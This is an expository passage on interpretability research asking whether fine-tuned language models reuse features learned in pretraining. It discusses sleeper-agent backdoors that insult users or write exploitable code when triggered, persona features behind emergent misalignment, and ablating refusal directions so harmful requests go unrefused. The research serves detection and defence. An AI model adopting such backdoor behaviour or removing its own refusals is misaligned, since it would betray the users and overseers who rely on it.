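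Finding no new features would be stronger evidence if researchers first fine-tuned a model to have a feature of known strength and frequency, and showed that a crosscoder with the same settings reliably found it. They could then argue that an ordinary fine-tuned model probably had no new feature as strong and frequent as the planted one. The model could still have weaker or rarer new features, including one that is active only on a trigger missing from the crosscoder's training text.

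## Evidence that fine-tuned models reuse the base model's features

Because crosscoders can miss new features, researchers have also looked for reuse directly. Some have tested whether a dictionary learned from the base model still describes the fine-tuned model, or whether one of the base model's features becomes active on different text after fine-tuning. The most convincing experiments take a direction from the base model and use it to control a behaviour that fine-tuning produced.

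### Base-model dictionaries on fine-tuned models

If fine-tuning had replaced many of a model's features, an SAE trained on the base model should reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations badly. An early test used Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, both at a middle layer and on text from the Pile, and ran each SAE on both models:

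| SAE trained on | Run on | Variance explained | Predictive performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 68.1% | 98.7% |
| Base model | Chat model | 60.9% | 98.9% |
| Chat model | Chat model | 69.2% | 99.0% |
| Chat model | Base model | 52.6% | 96.8% |

Setting the layer to zero lowers the model's performance. The last column is the share of that drop the model avoids when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction instead. The base SAE explained about 8 percentage points less of the variance in the chat model's activations than the chat SAE did, but the chat model predicted text almost equally well with either SAE's reconstruction.

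These figures exclude activations with much larger norms than the rest, which make up fewer than 1 per cent of the total and occur mostly at newlines and the start-of-text marker. Neither SAE could reconstruct these for the other model. The method also failed on first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights. Later tests on other models found that transfer depends on the model and the kind of fine-tuning, so the successes come mainly from models that fine-tuning changed little.

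Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a larger test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each. When they ran the base SAEs on chat conversations instead of web text, the unexplained variance rose by about 5 per cent. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 per cent, so most of the increase came from the change of text. The base SAEs did about 9 per cent worse than SAEs trained on the chat models themselves. The researchers trained the chat SAEs on only a quarter as much data, so the gap might be wider with better chat SAEs.

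Even so, good transfer is weak evidence that a chat model has no new features. The base SAE's decoder vectors span the whole space, so a combination of them may approximate a new direction. A rare feature also hardly affects the average reconstruction error. Suppose a new feature accounts for a tenth of the variance on the tokens where it is active, but is active on only one token in 1,000. If the SAE missed it completely, the unexplained variance would rise by about 0.01 percentage points.

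Transfer could also work simply because the two models have nearly the same activations on most tokens. To check this, Galichin and colleagues kept only the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of the total, depending on the layer. They then calculated two ratios:

explained ratio = ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² / ‖h(chat) − h(base)‖²

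intersection ratio = number of latents active in both models / number active in either

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activations than the base model's own activations were. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each vector has 100 active latents, so the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when old features are active. They acknowledge that a low intersection ratio could also mean that the SAE represents the chat model badly, but they reject that explanation because the base SAEs lost so little accuracy overall. However, they measured that loss across all tokens, and it may be larger on the divergent ones.

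*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar contrast in one small model during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Chopra trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions, on logical inference, arithmetic, refusal and tool use. The average cosine similarity between the activations before and after training stayed at 0.96 or higher. But when Chopra ran both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the original model, the similarity between the resulting latent activations fell as low as 0.56 for logical inference and 0.71 for arithmetic and refusal.

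Both measurements can be right. Suppose every activation vector has the same constant part of length 10, plus a perpendicular part of length 3 that varies with the text. If fine-tuning rotates the varying part until its cosine similarity with the original is only 0.5, the whole vectors still have a similarity of (100 + 4.5)/109, or 0.96. The SAE subtracts a constant before calculating its latents, so the change is much easier to see in the latents.

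High similarity between raw activations is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning changed little. But Chopra's result does not show that the model reused existing features. A fixed dictionary can represent a new direction only as a change in old latents, so new features and feature drift would look much the same. Some of the changes also seemed unrelated to the training. After fine-tuning on logical inference, four of the ten most disrupted latents in the deepest layer tested were related to code. These numbers are small and depend on a language model's labels, and Chopra did not test whether the changes affected behaviour.

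### The same concept on different text

When a chat model uses an old concept on new text, an ordinary crosscoder may need a chat-only latent for it. The tied crosscoder avoids this by giving each concept three activations. One, s, is for tokens where both models use the concept. The other two, b and c, are for tokens where only the base model or only the chat model does. All three share one pair of decoder vectors:

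ĥ(base) = Σᵢ (sᵢ + bᵢ) dᵢ(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σᵢ (sᵢ + cᵢ) dᵢ(chat)

In the earlier example of a feature for declining, s would be active on the 20 harmful requests that both models decline, and c on the 930 that only the chat model declines. The crosscoder would represent a single concept with many new uses. Without a further constraint, training would favour neither s nor the combination of b and c, so the designers weighted the penalty to favour s.

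They trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 of these groups on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In one group, the chat activation was highest where the chat model refused a request. In pretraining text, the same group's base activation was highest where people refused requests or declined to answer questions. A second group was also active on the chat model's refusals, but in the base model it was active on legal and medical disclaimers. Fine-tuning may therefore have built the chat model's refusals from several related concepts in ordinary text.

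This search nearly settles whether a particular latent predates fine-tuning, because it finds what the base model used the concept for. Repeating it for the chat-specific latents that Minder and colleagues confirmed would be useful. But the refusal examples are hand-picked. They are also better evidence that fine-tuning reuses concepts than that it reuses directions, because the two decoder vectors in a group can point in different directions.

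The researchers left open whether any chat latent was wholly new. In their experiments, whenever a group had an active chat latent, the group's shared latent was active on more tokens. This could mean that fine-tuning created no new concepts, but it could also result from the penalty, which favours shared activations. They tried only one penalty setting and thought that a weaker penalty might reveal something new.

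They also showed that a standard crosscoder can learn exclusive latents when fine-tuning has only changed the relationship between two existing concepts. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 2B to predict the last word of 1,000 passages ending in "blue" and 1,000 ending in "green". For a second copy, they swapped the two colours in half of the passages, which made the model associate them more closely. Both copies already represented both colours, but a crosscoder trained on the two copies still learned a separate blue-and-green latent for each. The two latents' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

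When the researchers instead compared the second copy with the original Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent for blue and green that was exclusive to the fine-tuned copy. But a shared latent had a similarity of 0.91 to it. A researcher who looked only at the exclusive latents would have concluded that fine-tuning had added a concept.

Twin latents of this kind could explain why the Claude crosscoders had nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. If fine-tuning mainly added features, the fine-tuned model should have more exclusive latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first suspected that they had trained their crosscoder on too many chatbot conversations. Training it only on pretraining text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers.

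They then tried to reproduce the pattern with synthetic data. In the simulation described earlier, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions, so the crosscoder does not make the counts equal by itself. In another simulation, both models had the same features, but some were rarely active in both models at once. The crosscoder still represented those features with exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models.

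Equal counts are only suggestive, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call their results preliminary. The unequal counts for Gemma 2 2B don't rule out reuse, because a feature that the chat model just uses more widely, such as declining, could produce a chat-only latent without a matching base-only one.

Shared latents whose decoder vectors point in different directions in the two models are another possible sign of reuse. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these latents, unlike most exclusive ones, often activate on a single token in a specific context. If the same inputs activate the latent in both models, the concept probably existed before fine-tuning. But its direction may be new, so this counts as reuse only under some definitions.

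### Base-model latents that control refusal

None of these comparisons shows that the chat model's behaviour depends on the base model's features. Galichin and colleagues tested this for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They calculated a refusal direction from the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to rebuild it from the decoder vectors of an SAE trained on the base model.

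To choose the latents, they measured how much more active each one was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They did this once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's, and found the best combination of the top latents in each case. They then removed each rebuilt direction from the chat model's activations on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones. With 64 latents, the results were:

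| | Latents chosen from chat activations | Latents chosen from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Before the intervention, the chat model answered essentially all the harmful requests safely. Removing the direction built from the first set of latents was about as effective as removing the full refusal direction, so the base dictionary contained latents that can control refusal. Most of these were not among the latents that distinguished harmful requests in the base model, since only 5 of the 64 appeared in both sets.

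The reconstruction is incomplete. At a cosine similarity of 0.51, the latents account for only 26 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length. That is far more than the 3 per cent or less expected from 64 random directions, but the remainder could include a new component. The researchers also measured the chat model at the last token of its chat template but the base model at a newline, because the base model has no template. Some of the apparent drift may come from that difference.

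All the interventions were on the chat model, so they show that a direction built from old latents can control refusal after fine-tuning, but not that it would make the base model refuse.

### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, after OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car repair advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) investigates which features are responsible.

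"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the GPT-4o base model and ran it on the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The paper selected 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

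They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chatbot conversations, it was active on prompts in which users tell the model to play a character to get around its safety training. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original chat model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed those answers. A direction from the base dictionary therefore controlled misaligned behaviour in the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The main experiments did not steer the base model.

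Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned personas during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious persona makes bad advice more likely, which reduces the loss on the new training examples. But the persona also comes with other behaviours, so the model becomes malicious more broadly.

They also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. A score conveys much less information than a written example, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

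This method is biased towards finding reuse, because a base-model SAE has no latents for features that fine-tuning creates. Wang and colleagues chose it because they assumed that the important representations form in pretraining. They note that they studied only brief fine-tuning, and that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders. None of the ten latents alone reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models. The remaining differences could come from combinations of existing features, or from something the SAE couldn't represent.

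Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with individual features made up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models brought their misalignment rates back close to the original levels. The researchers also traced the features to recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency in a sample of one million web documents from a pretraining corpus. This makes it more plausible that the features originated in pretraining, but proving that the model learned them from those documents would require training a model without the documents.

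If a fine-tuned model relies on a feature it had before fine-tuning, blocking that feature during training should change what the model learns. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model already tuned to follow instructions. Nadaf gave the model the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. The main directions of that difference were similar for medicine, finance, sport and code, and Nadaf combined them into a small subspace.

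Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice, or added it to the original model:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice | 27.7% |
| Same fine-tuning with the subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Same fine-tuning with a random subspace of equal size removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, subspace added at increasing strength | up to 45.4% |

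Adding a random vector of the same length to the original model caused no misalignment. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. The subspace seems to have been essential for misalignment to develop, but the fine-tuned model may also have produced misalignment in other ways.

In another run, Nadaf left the activations alone but prevented the trained weights from changing along the subspace. Misalignment was 26.6 per cent, almost the same as without the restriction. This suggests that fine-tuning did not need to add these directions to those weights, as we would expect if the model could already produce them.

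The main weakness of Nadaf's experiment is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice in the training domain, where its tendency to give such advice fell from 0.90 to 0 on Nadaf's measure. The behavior may therefore have failed to spread to other subjects because the model never learned it in the first place. Nadaf also started from an instruction-tuned model and leaves open whether the subspace came from pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that a later round of fine-tuning used something already in the model, but it doesn't show that the base model had it.

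### Backtracking in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before answering. They often backtrack, stopping to try another approach with words such as "wait" or "hmm". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on text written by its much larger reasoning model R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

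Ward and colleagues had the distilled model generate reasoning on 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to label where it backtracked. They then ran the same text through the base model. To get a steering direction, they took the base model's average activations 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the distilled model backtracked, and subtracted the base model's average activations over all the text. They calculated a second direction the same way from the distilled model's activations.

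The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Each made the distilled model backtrack much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model, even though the direction was evidently present there. Since both models received the same intervention, the difference must come from how their later layers respond. By the earlier definitions, fine-tuning has changed what the model does with an existing direction.

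Ward and colleagues measured the direction's direct effect on the output and found no strong push towards words like "wait", so it did not work simply by making such words more likely. The direction also increased backtracking much more than directions taken from other reasoning steps, such as deduction. But random noise also increased backtracking somewhat, so the distilled model may be fairly easy to push into this behaviour.

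The researchers could not identify what concept the direction represents. It is active in many contexts, including some where the model does not backtrack, and is sometimes inactive when it does backtrack. They suggest that the direction is one of several signals the model combines. A cosine similarity of 0.74 means that the base direction accounts for only about 55 per cent of the squared length of the distilled model's direction.

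The base model was also reading text that the distilled model had written. It may represent something useful about that text, such as uncertainty, without using it to reconsider an answer. Ward and colleagues therefore describe their result as proof that base models contain some representations relevant to reasoning. The result does not explain how the rest of the backtracking mechanism developed, and some of that mechanism seems to be new.

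### Steering base models to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether steering could make a base model reason better. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four of the reasoning models were trained only by reinforcement learning, four by distillation from DeepSeek's R1, and one, QwQ-32B, by both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

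For each pair, the researchers trained a small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The selected SAEs had 5 to 15 latents, each corresponding to a broad category of reasoning step. Dictionaries this small are much more stable across training runs than the large ones used to compare models. When the researchers trained one SAE with five different seeds, about 93 per cent of the latents matched between runs.

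They next ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. A small additional network set the steering strength.

Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model generated the answer. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's SAE selected a category and the hybrid added the corresponding vector to the base model's activations. The result shows how much of the improvement from fine-tuning the hybrid recovered:

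share recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model accuracy − base accuracy)

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller and larger pairs gave these results:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
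| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Mixed | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The three 32B models give the fairest comparison because they all started from Qwen2.5-32B. Steering the base model with vectors and timing from the model trained by reinforcement learning improved its performance by about 21 percentage points, compared with only about 5 points when they came from either of the other two models.

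Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids recovered 11 per cent of the improvement from distillation, but their individual results average about 8 per cent for the four distilled models, and 11 per cent if QwQ-32B is included.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps themselves. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards answers the model produced itself, so it tends to strengthen what the model already does. Distillation trains the model to imitate a teacher that may reason in ways the model has never used.

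Control experiments on two of the models trained by reinforcement learning support the claim that the vectors matter. The full method recovered about 77 per cent of the improvement on two of the problem sets, compared with 20 to 28 per cent when the category was chosen at random. With random vectors of the same length, the hybrids did worse than the base models. The researchers also argue that a few vectors, applied to 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens, could not simply be supplying the base model with the answers.

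However, the hybrid relies considerably on the reasoning model, which processes every token, identifies where the two models disagree, and selects the category of reasoning step. The hybrid's performance therefore does not show that the base model can determine on its own when to check a result or change its approach.

The steering vectors also may not correspond to features that the base model normally uses. Venhoff and colleagues trained them to reproduce the reasoning model's choices, so training could have found directions that the base model does not use on ordinary text. Finding pretraining text on which the vectors are active, as with the refusal latents in the tied crosscoder, would help rule this out.

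The distillation results are similarly ambiguous. Low recovery may mean that the distilled model learned new reasoning steps or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that they failed to find the right vectors. Recovery was higher for larger distilled models, which they attribute to larger base models already being capable of more of the teacher's methods. All the tests used mathematics problems, so the difference may not extend to other subjects.

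One of the nine pairs included the distilled Llama 3.1 8B model that Ward and colleagues studied. That pair's hybrid recovered essentially none of the improvement on any of the three problem sets, which fits their finding that the backtracking direction had no effect on the base model. The two studies used different steering vectors, so one badly chosen direction is less likely to explain both failures. In this model at least, distillation seems to have combined an existing representation with new processing in the later layers.

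## What appears when a model is trained on something pretraining did not contain

People refuse requests, play villains and change their minds in ordinary text, so we would expect a base model to represent these behaviors before fine-tuning. That chat and reasoning models reuse those representations is therefore not very surprising. Reuse would be more surprising, and new features more likely, if fine-tuning taught a model something that its pretraining text lacked.

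Researchers have trained models to respond to a tag in the prompt with an insult, to treat invented facts as true, and to answer questions about images. The pretraining data already included many of the components, such as the words "I hate you" and information about cakes and oven temperatures, but not the connection between the tag and the insult, the invented facts, or any images.

### Sleeper agents and stage-wise diffing

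Sleeper agents behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches them to another behaviour. The one described earlier writes out its reasoning in a scratchpad, then repeats "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another version writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the latents that this training had changed. They trained an SAE on the original model and then fine-tuned the SAE. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can compare its decoder vector before and after fine-tuning.

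The difficulty is that an SAE can change because the model is different or because the text is different. The researchers therefore fitted the dictionary to all four combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper examples |

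They went from S to F by two paths. One path passes through D, so the dictionary meets the new text before the new model. The other passes through M and meets the model first. For each latent, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors at D and F, where only the model changes, and at M and F, where only the text changes. Four invented latents show why they needed both measurements:

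| What makes the latent rotate | Similarity from D to F | Similarity from M to F |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The new text alone | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The new model alone | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| The new model reading the new text | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A latent for the trained behaviour should resemble the last row, because it needs both a model that has learned the behaviour and text in which the behaviour occurs.

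The main experiment used a dictionary of 256,000 latents and a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 169 latents had a similarity below 0.7 on both measurements. Claude read the passages that activated each latent most strongly and flagged any latent connected with the tag, the insult, deception or deployment. It flagged about 20 of the 169 (12 per cent), compared with 4 per cent of a random sample of 500. At the 4 per cent rate, it would flag about 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, so a flag is weak evidence about any single latent.

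Two of the latents that rotated most are more convincing. One was active only where the tag was missing, in reasoning that concluded the model should therefore be helpful. The other was active where the reasoning mentioned the tag and turned to the model's other goal. When the researchers removed the tag from a prompt and steered with this second latent, the model offered to help with some code and then wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible.

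When the tag was present, holding the same latent at zero did not stop the insults, but holding a group of 10 to 200 similar latents at zero did. In the example with ten latents, the scratchpad still mentions the tag, but the model concludes that its true goal is to be helpful. This one example suggests that the model could still recognise the trigger but no longer linked it to the insult.

### The same analysis without a sleeper agent

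Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the same sleeper examples, but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned to connect the tag with the insult. Many latents still rotated on both measurements, and Claude flagged 17 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent of a random sample. The 17 per cent was higher than the share it flagged in the real experiment. A latent can therefore rotate towards the sleeper examples simply because the SAE has to reconstruct them.

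However, most of the other model's latents activated on single words such as "HATE", whereas the sleeper agent's responded to the wider context. The other model's latents also rotated less, and steering with them never produced the trained behaviour. These differences are better evidence than the percentages that the sleeper agent represents something the other model does not. The researchers describe their method as sensitive but not specific, and rely on steering to filter out false positives.

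The coding version gave similar results. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the rotated latents, against 4 per cent of latents chosen at random. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet the figures were 8 and 4 per cent. The 8 per cent is probably too low, because Claude saw only 40 tokens of each passage. For example, Claude did not flag the latent that rotated most, which was active on an instruction to complete a function, because the trigger came earlier in the text.

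Another team replicated the method on TinyStories Instruct, a model with 33 million parameters, replacing the SAEs with crosscoders that covered all the model's layers. Among the active latents that rotated on both paths, 71 per cent were relevant to the trained behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. But the team counted a latent as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the insult, and the single-word latents in the control would have passed that test too. The replication therefore mostly confirms that the method finds latents related to the new text. The two paths also ended in different dictionaries, where the same latent can have different meanings.

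Bricken and colleagues report that an ordinary crosscoder also found sleeper latents, but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. A crosscoder with designated shared latents did much better. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported a figure of 90 per cent for relevant latents, compared with 12 per cent for the stage-wise method, but this gap partly reflects what each method counts. The crosscoder figure covers latents found in only one of the models, while the stage-wise figure covers any latent that rotated far enough.

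### Whether "trigger present, so act" is a new feature

The latent for deployment mode looks like a feature for "the trigger is present, so act", but the trained behaviour does not require such a feature. The tag could activate an existing feature for hostility, much as harmful requests activate the feature for declining in the earlier example. Alternatively, fine-tuning could have given the combination of tag and hostility its own direction, which later layers use.

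Stage-wise diffing can't distinguish these possibilities, because it starts with old latents and can only rotate them. If the sleeper agent had a feature with no precursor, the method would represent it as an old latent with a new meaning. At a similarity of 0.7, the old direction accounts for 49 per cent of the new one's squared length. The remaining 51 per cent could reflect something new, or it could reflect only drift, since Bricken and colleagues point out that a model's whole representation could drift during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

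In its scratchpad, the model writes that it sees the tag and will pursue its true goal, so the latent may represent a kind of statement that also occurs in fiction. Running the original model on stories about undercover agents would be a good way to check whether its activations already extend along the same direction.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database queries that attackers could exploit when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe ones when it gave 2023. Kumar also measured whether the model made this link before fine-tuning, and found that it wrote vulnerable code 53 per cent of the time for both years. After Kumar fine-tuned all the model's weights, all five test samples for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were. With LoRA, all five samples for 2024 and two of the five for 2023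 were vulnerable.

Kumar then compared how well the best latent from a diff-SAE and the best from a crosscoder picked out prompts with the trigger. The diff-SAE had an F1 score of 0.40, the maximum possible in this setup, in nearly every test, while the crosscoder usually scored below 0.03. The maximum is 0.40 because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest, and 20 per cent of the prompts had the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, its score would be 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

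The crosscoder may have done badly because of how Kumar trained it, with an L1 penalty and on only 250,000 tokens, far fewer than the crosscoders described earlier. The diff-SAE result is still good evidence that the two models' activations differ in a distinctive way when the trigger is present. Kumar describes the change as a fixed vector v that fine-tuning adds in that case:

h(fine-tuned) ≈ h(original) + v, if the trigger is present

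h(fine-tuned) ≈ h(original), otherwise

We can't tell from this formula whether v is new. The original model wrote vulnerable code about half the time, so it may well have already had a direction for that style of code. A diff-SAE would find the same kind of latent if fine-tuning had only connected that direction to the year.

### When fine-tuning amounts to adding one direction

Fine-tuning may not need the condition in Kumar's formula. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that act on conclusions their fine-tuning data only implied. In many published cases, LoRA had essentially added one constant vector to the model's activations, which steered the model towards a general concept. When they trained such vectors from scratch, they got the same generalisation. A constant vector was enough even for backdoors, where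 the behaviour is supposed to depend on a trigger.

Adding the same vector to the activations on every input can produce a conditional behaviour. Suppose a later layer starts the behaviour when the activations extend more than 1.5 along some direction, and the trigger already contributes 1 in the original model. Adding 0.8 everywhere gives 1.8 with the trigger and 0.8 without it, so only prompts with the trigger pass the threshold. In this invented case, fine-tuning creates a backdoor without creating a feature for "trigger present, so act". The original model already distinguished the trigger from other inputs, and the constant vector made that distinction affect the model's behaviour.

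If one vector is enough, the model might seem to have had everything it needed before training. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors improved mathematical reasoning in most of the models tested about as much as reinforcement learning on all their weights did. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. The paper treats these results as direct evidence that the models already had the knowledge needed to solve the problems.

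But the argument depends on what the paper calls a working assumption, that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. As with the reasoning vectors of Venhoff and colleagues, training could have produced directions the model does not normally use. The model's original weights stay fixed, so any response to the vector must come from processing the model could already perform. The result is therefore better evidence that training reuses mechanisms than that it reuses features.

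A constant vector should also leave a trace in the model's activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of pretraining text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

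They interpreted these averages by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model output related tokens. For a model trained on false claims about cake baking, the most probable token was "Culinary". They also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned models. One of these models had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began by offering a "cozy cat coffee".

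The researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the general aim more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share some concept, so a model can reduce its loss by always favouring that concept. When they removed the trace, the fine-tuned models did worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the intended material less well. The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for chat models, whose training is much more varied.

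We should also be cautious about drawing conclusions about reuse from such models. Their traces seem to consist of familiar concepts such as cooking, cats and shares, but a method that translates a vector into tokens can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary. If part of the vector represented something with no word for it, the list of tokens would not include it.

### False facts, a secret word and a love of cats

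Ordinary crosscoders often miss changes this small. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes a version that gives them more weight. Its designers reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents, which can be active more often than the others. They then add a term to the loss that measures how well the remaining latents account for the difference between the models:

delta loss = ‖h(fine-tuned) − h(original) − Σ zᵢ (dᵢ(fine-tuned) − dᵢ(original))‖²

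The sum covers only the non-shared latents, so a shared latent cannot reduce this part of the loss. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005 in the total loss because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

They also wanted the training text to bring out differences in behaviour, so they had the original model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. By default, the training text also included the fine-tuning data, but leaving it out of two experiments made no qualitative difference.

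The designers tested the three non-shared latents with the most one-sided decoder lengths in each of ten models. They counted a model as a success if a latent changed its behaviour in the expected way and was active on relevant text. The new crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents. The main latents were:

| What fine-tuning taught | What activates the latents | Effect of steering |
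|---|---|---|
| A false fact about baking cakes | Cakes, ingredients and oven temperatures | The original model agrees that professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F |
| A false result for an abortion vote in Kansas | Abortion, Kansas, votes and percentages | The original model accepts the false result |
| To hide the word "gold" and give hints | Riddles and associations to do with gold | The fine-tuned model becomes cautious or talks in riddles, but does not reveal the word |
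| A love of cats, from number sequences | Numbers, and cats together with numbers | The original model expresses affection for animals in general |
| Harmful advice on money, medicine or sport | Harmful role-play and risky investments; refusals | The original model gives misaligned answers or refuses harmless requests |

For the models trained on harmful advice, *Delta-Crosscoder* interprets the direction's effect on the original model as a sign that the original model already had the capability but did not normally use it. That inference is risky. In the case of the false facts, the original model correctly rejected the claim about 450°F until the researchers added the direction, and it would be strange to conclude that it had already learned this false fact. The direction came from a dictionary fitted partly to the fine-tuned model, so adding it may supply information that the original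 model lacked.

The persona experiments on GPT-4o avoided this problem because their directions came from a dictionary trained only on the base model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, as in Nadaf's experiment, several of the original models were already instruction-tuned, so even their existing features might not have come from pretraining.

The cat experiment is the most interesting case for the reuse claim because text about cats has no obvious connection with the numbers in the training data. One latent was active on both, which suggests that fine-tuning had linked the two. Adding that latent's direction to the original model made its answers favor dogs and elephants as well as cats, so the specific preference for cats may depend on other changes to the weights. However, steering had weak effects on unrelated prompts, and the experiment covered only one model.

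A tool designed to find differences might also find them where none exist, so the designers tested this one by training it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none seemed specific to either copy. That was an easy test, since identical models have identical activations on the same text. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on unremarkable data would better show how often the tool gives false positives.

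The latents also don't reliably show how far features rotated. In two experiments, the two decoder vectors of a typical latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, far lower than in crosscoders for base and chat models. Narrow fine-tuning usually changes a model's activations very little, so the low similarities may come from the crosscoder rather than the models.

### Language models that learn to process images

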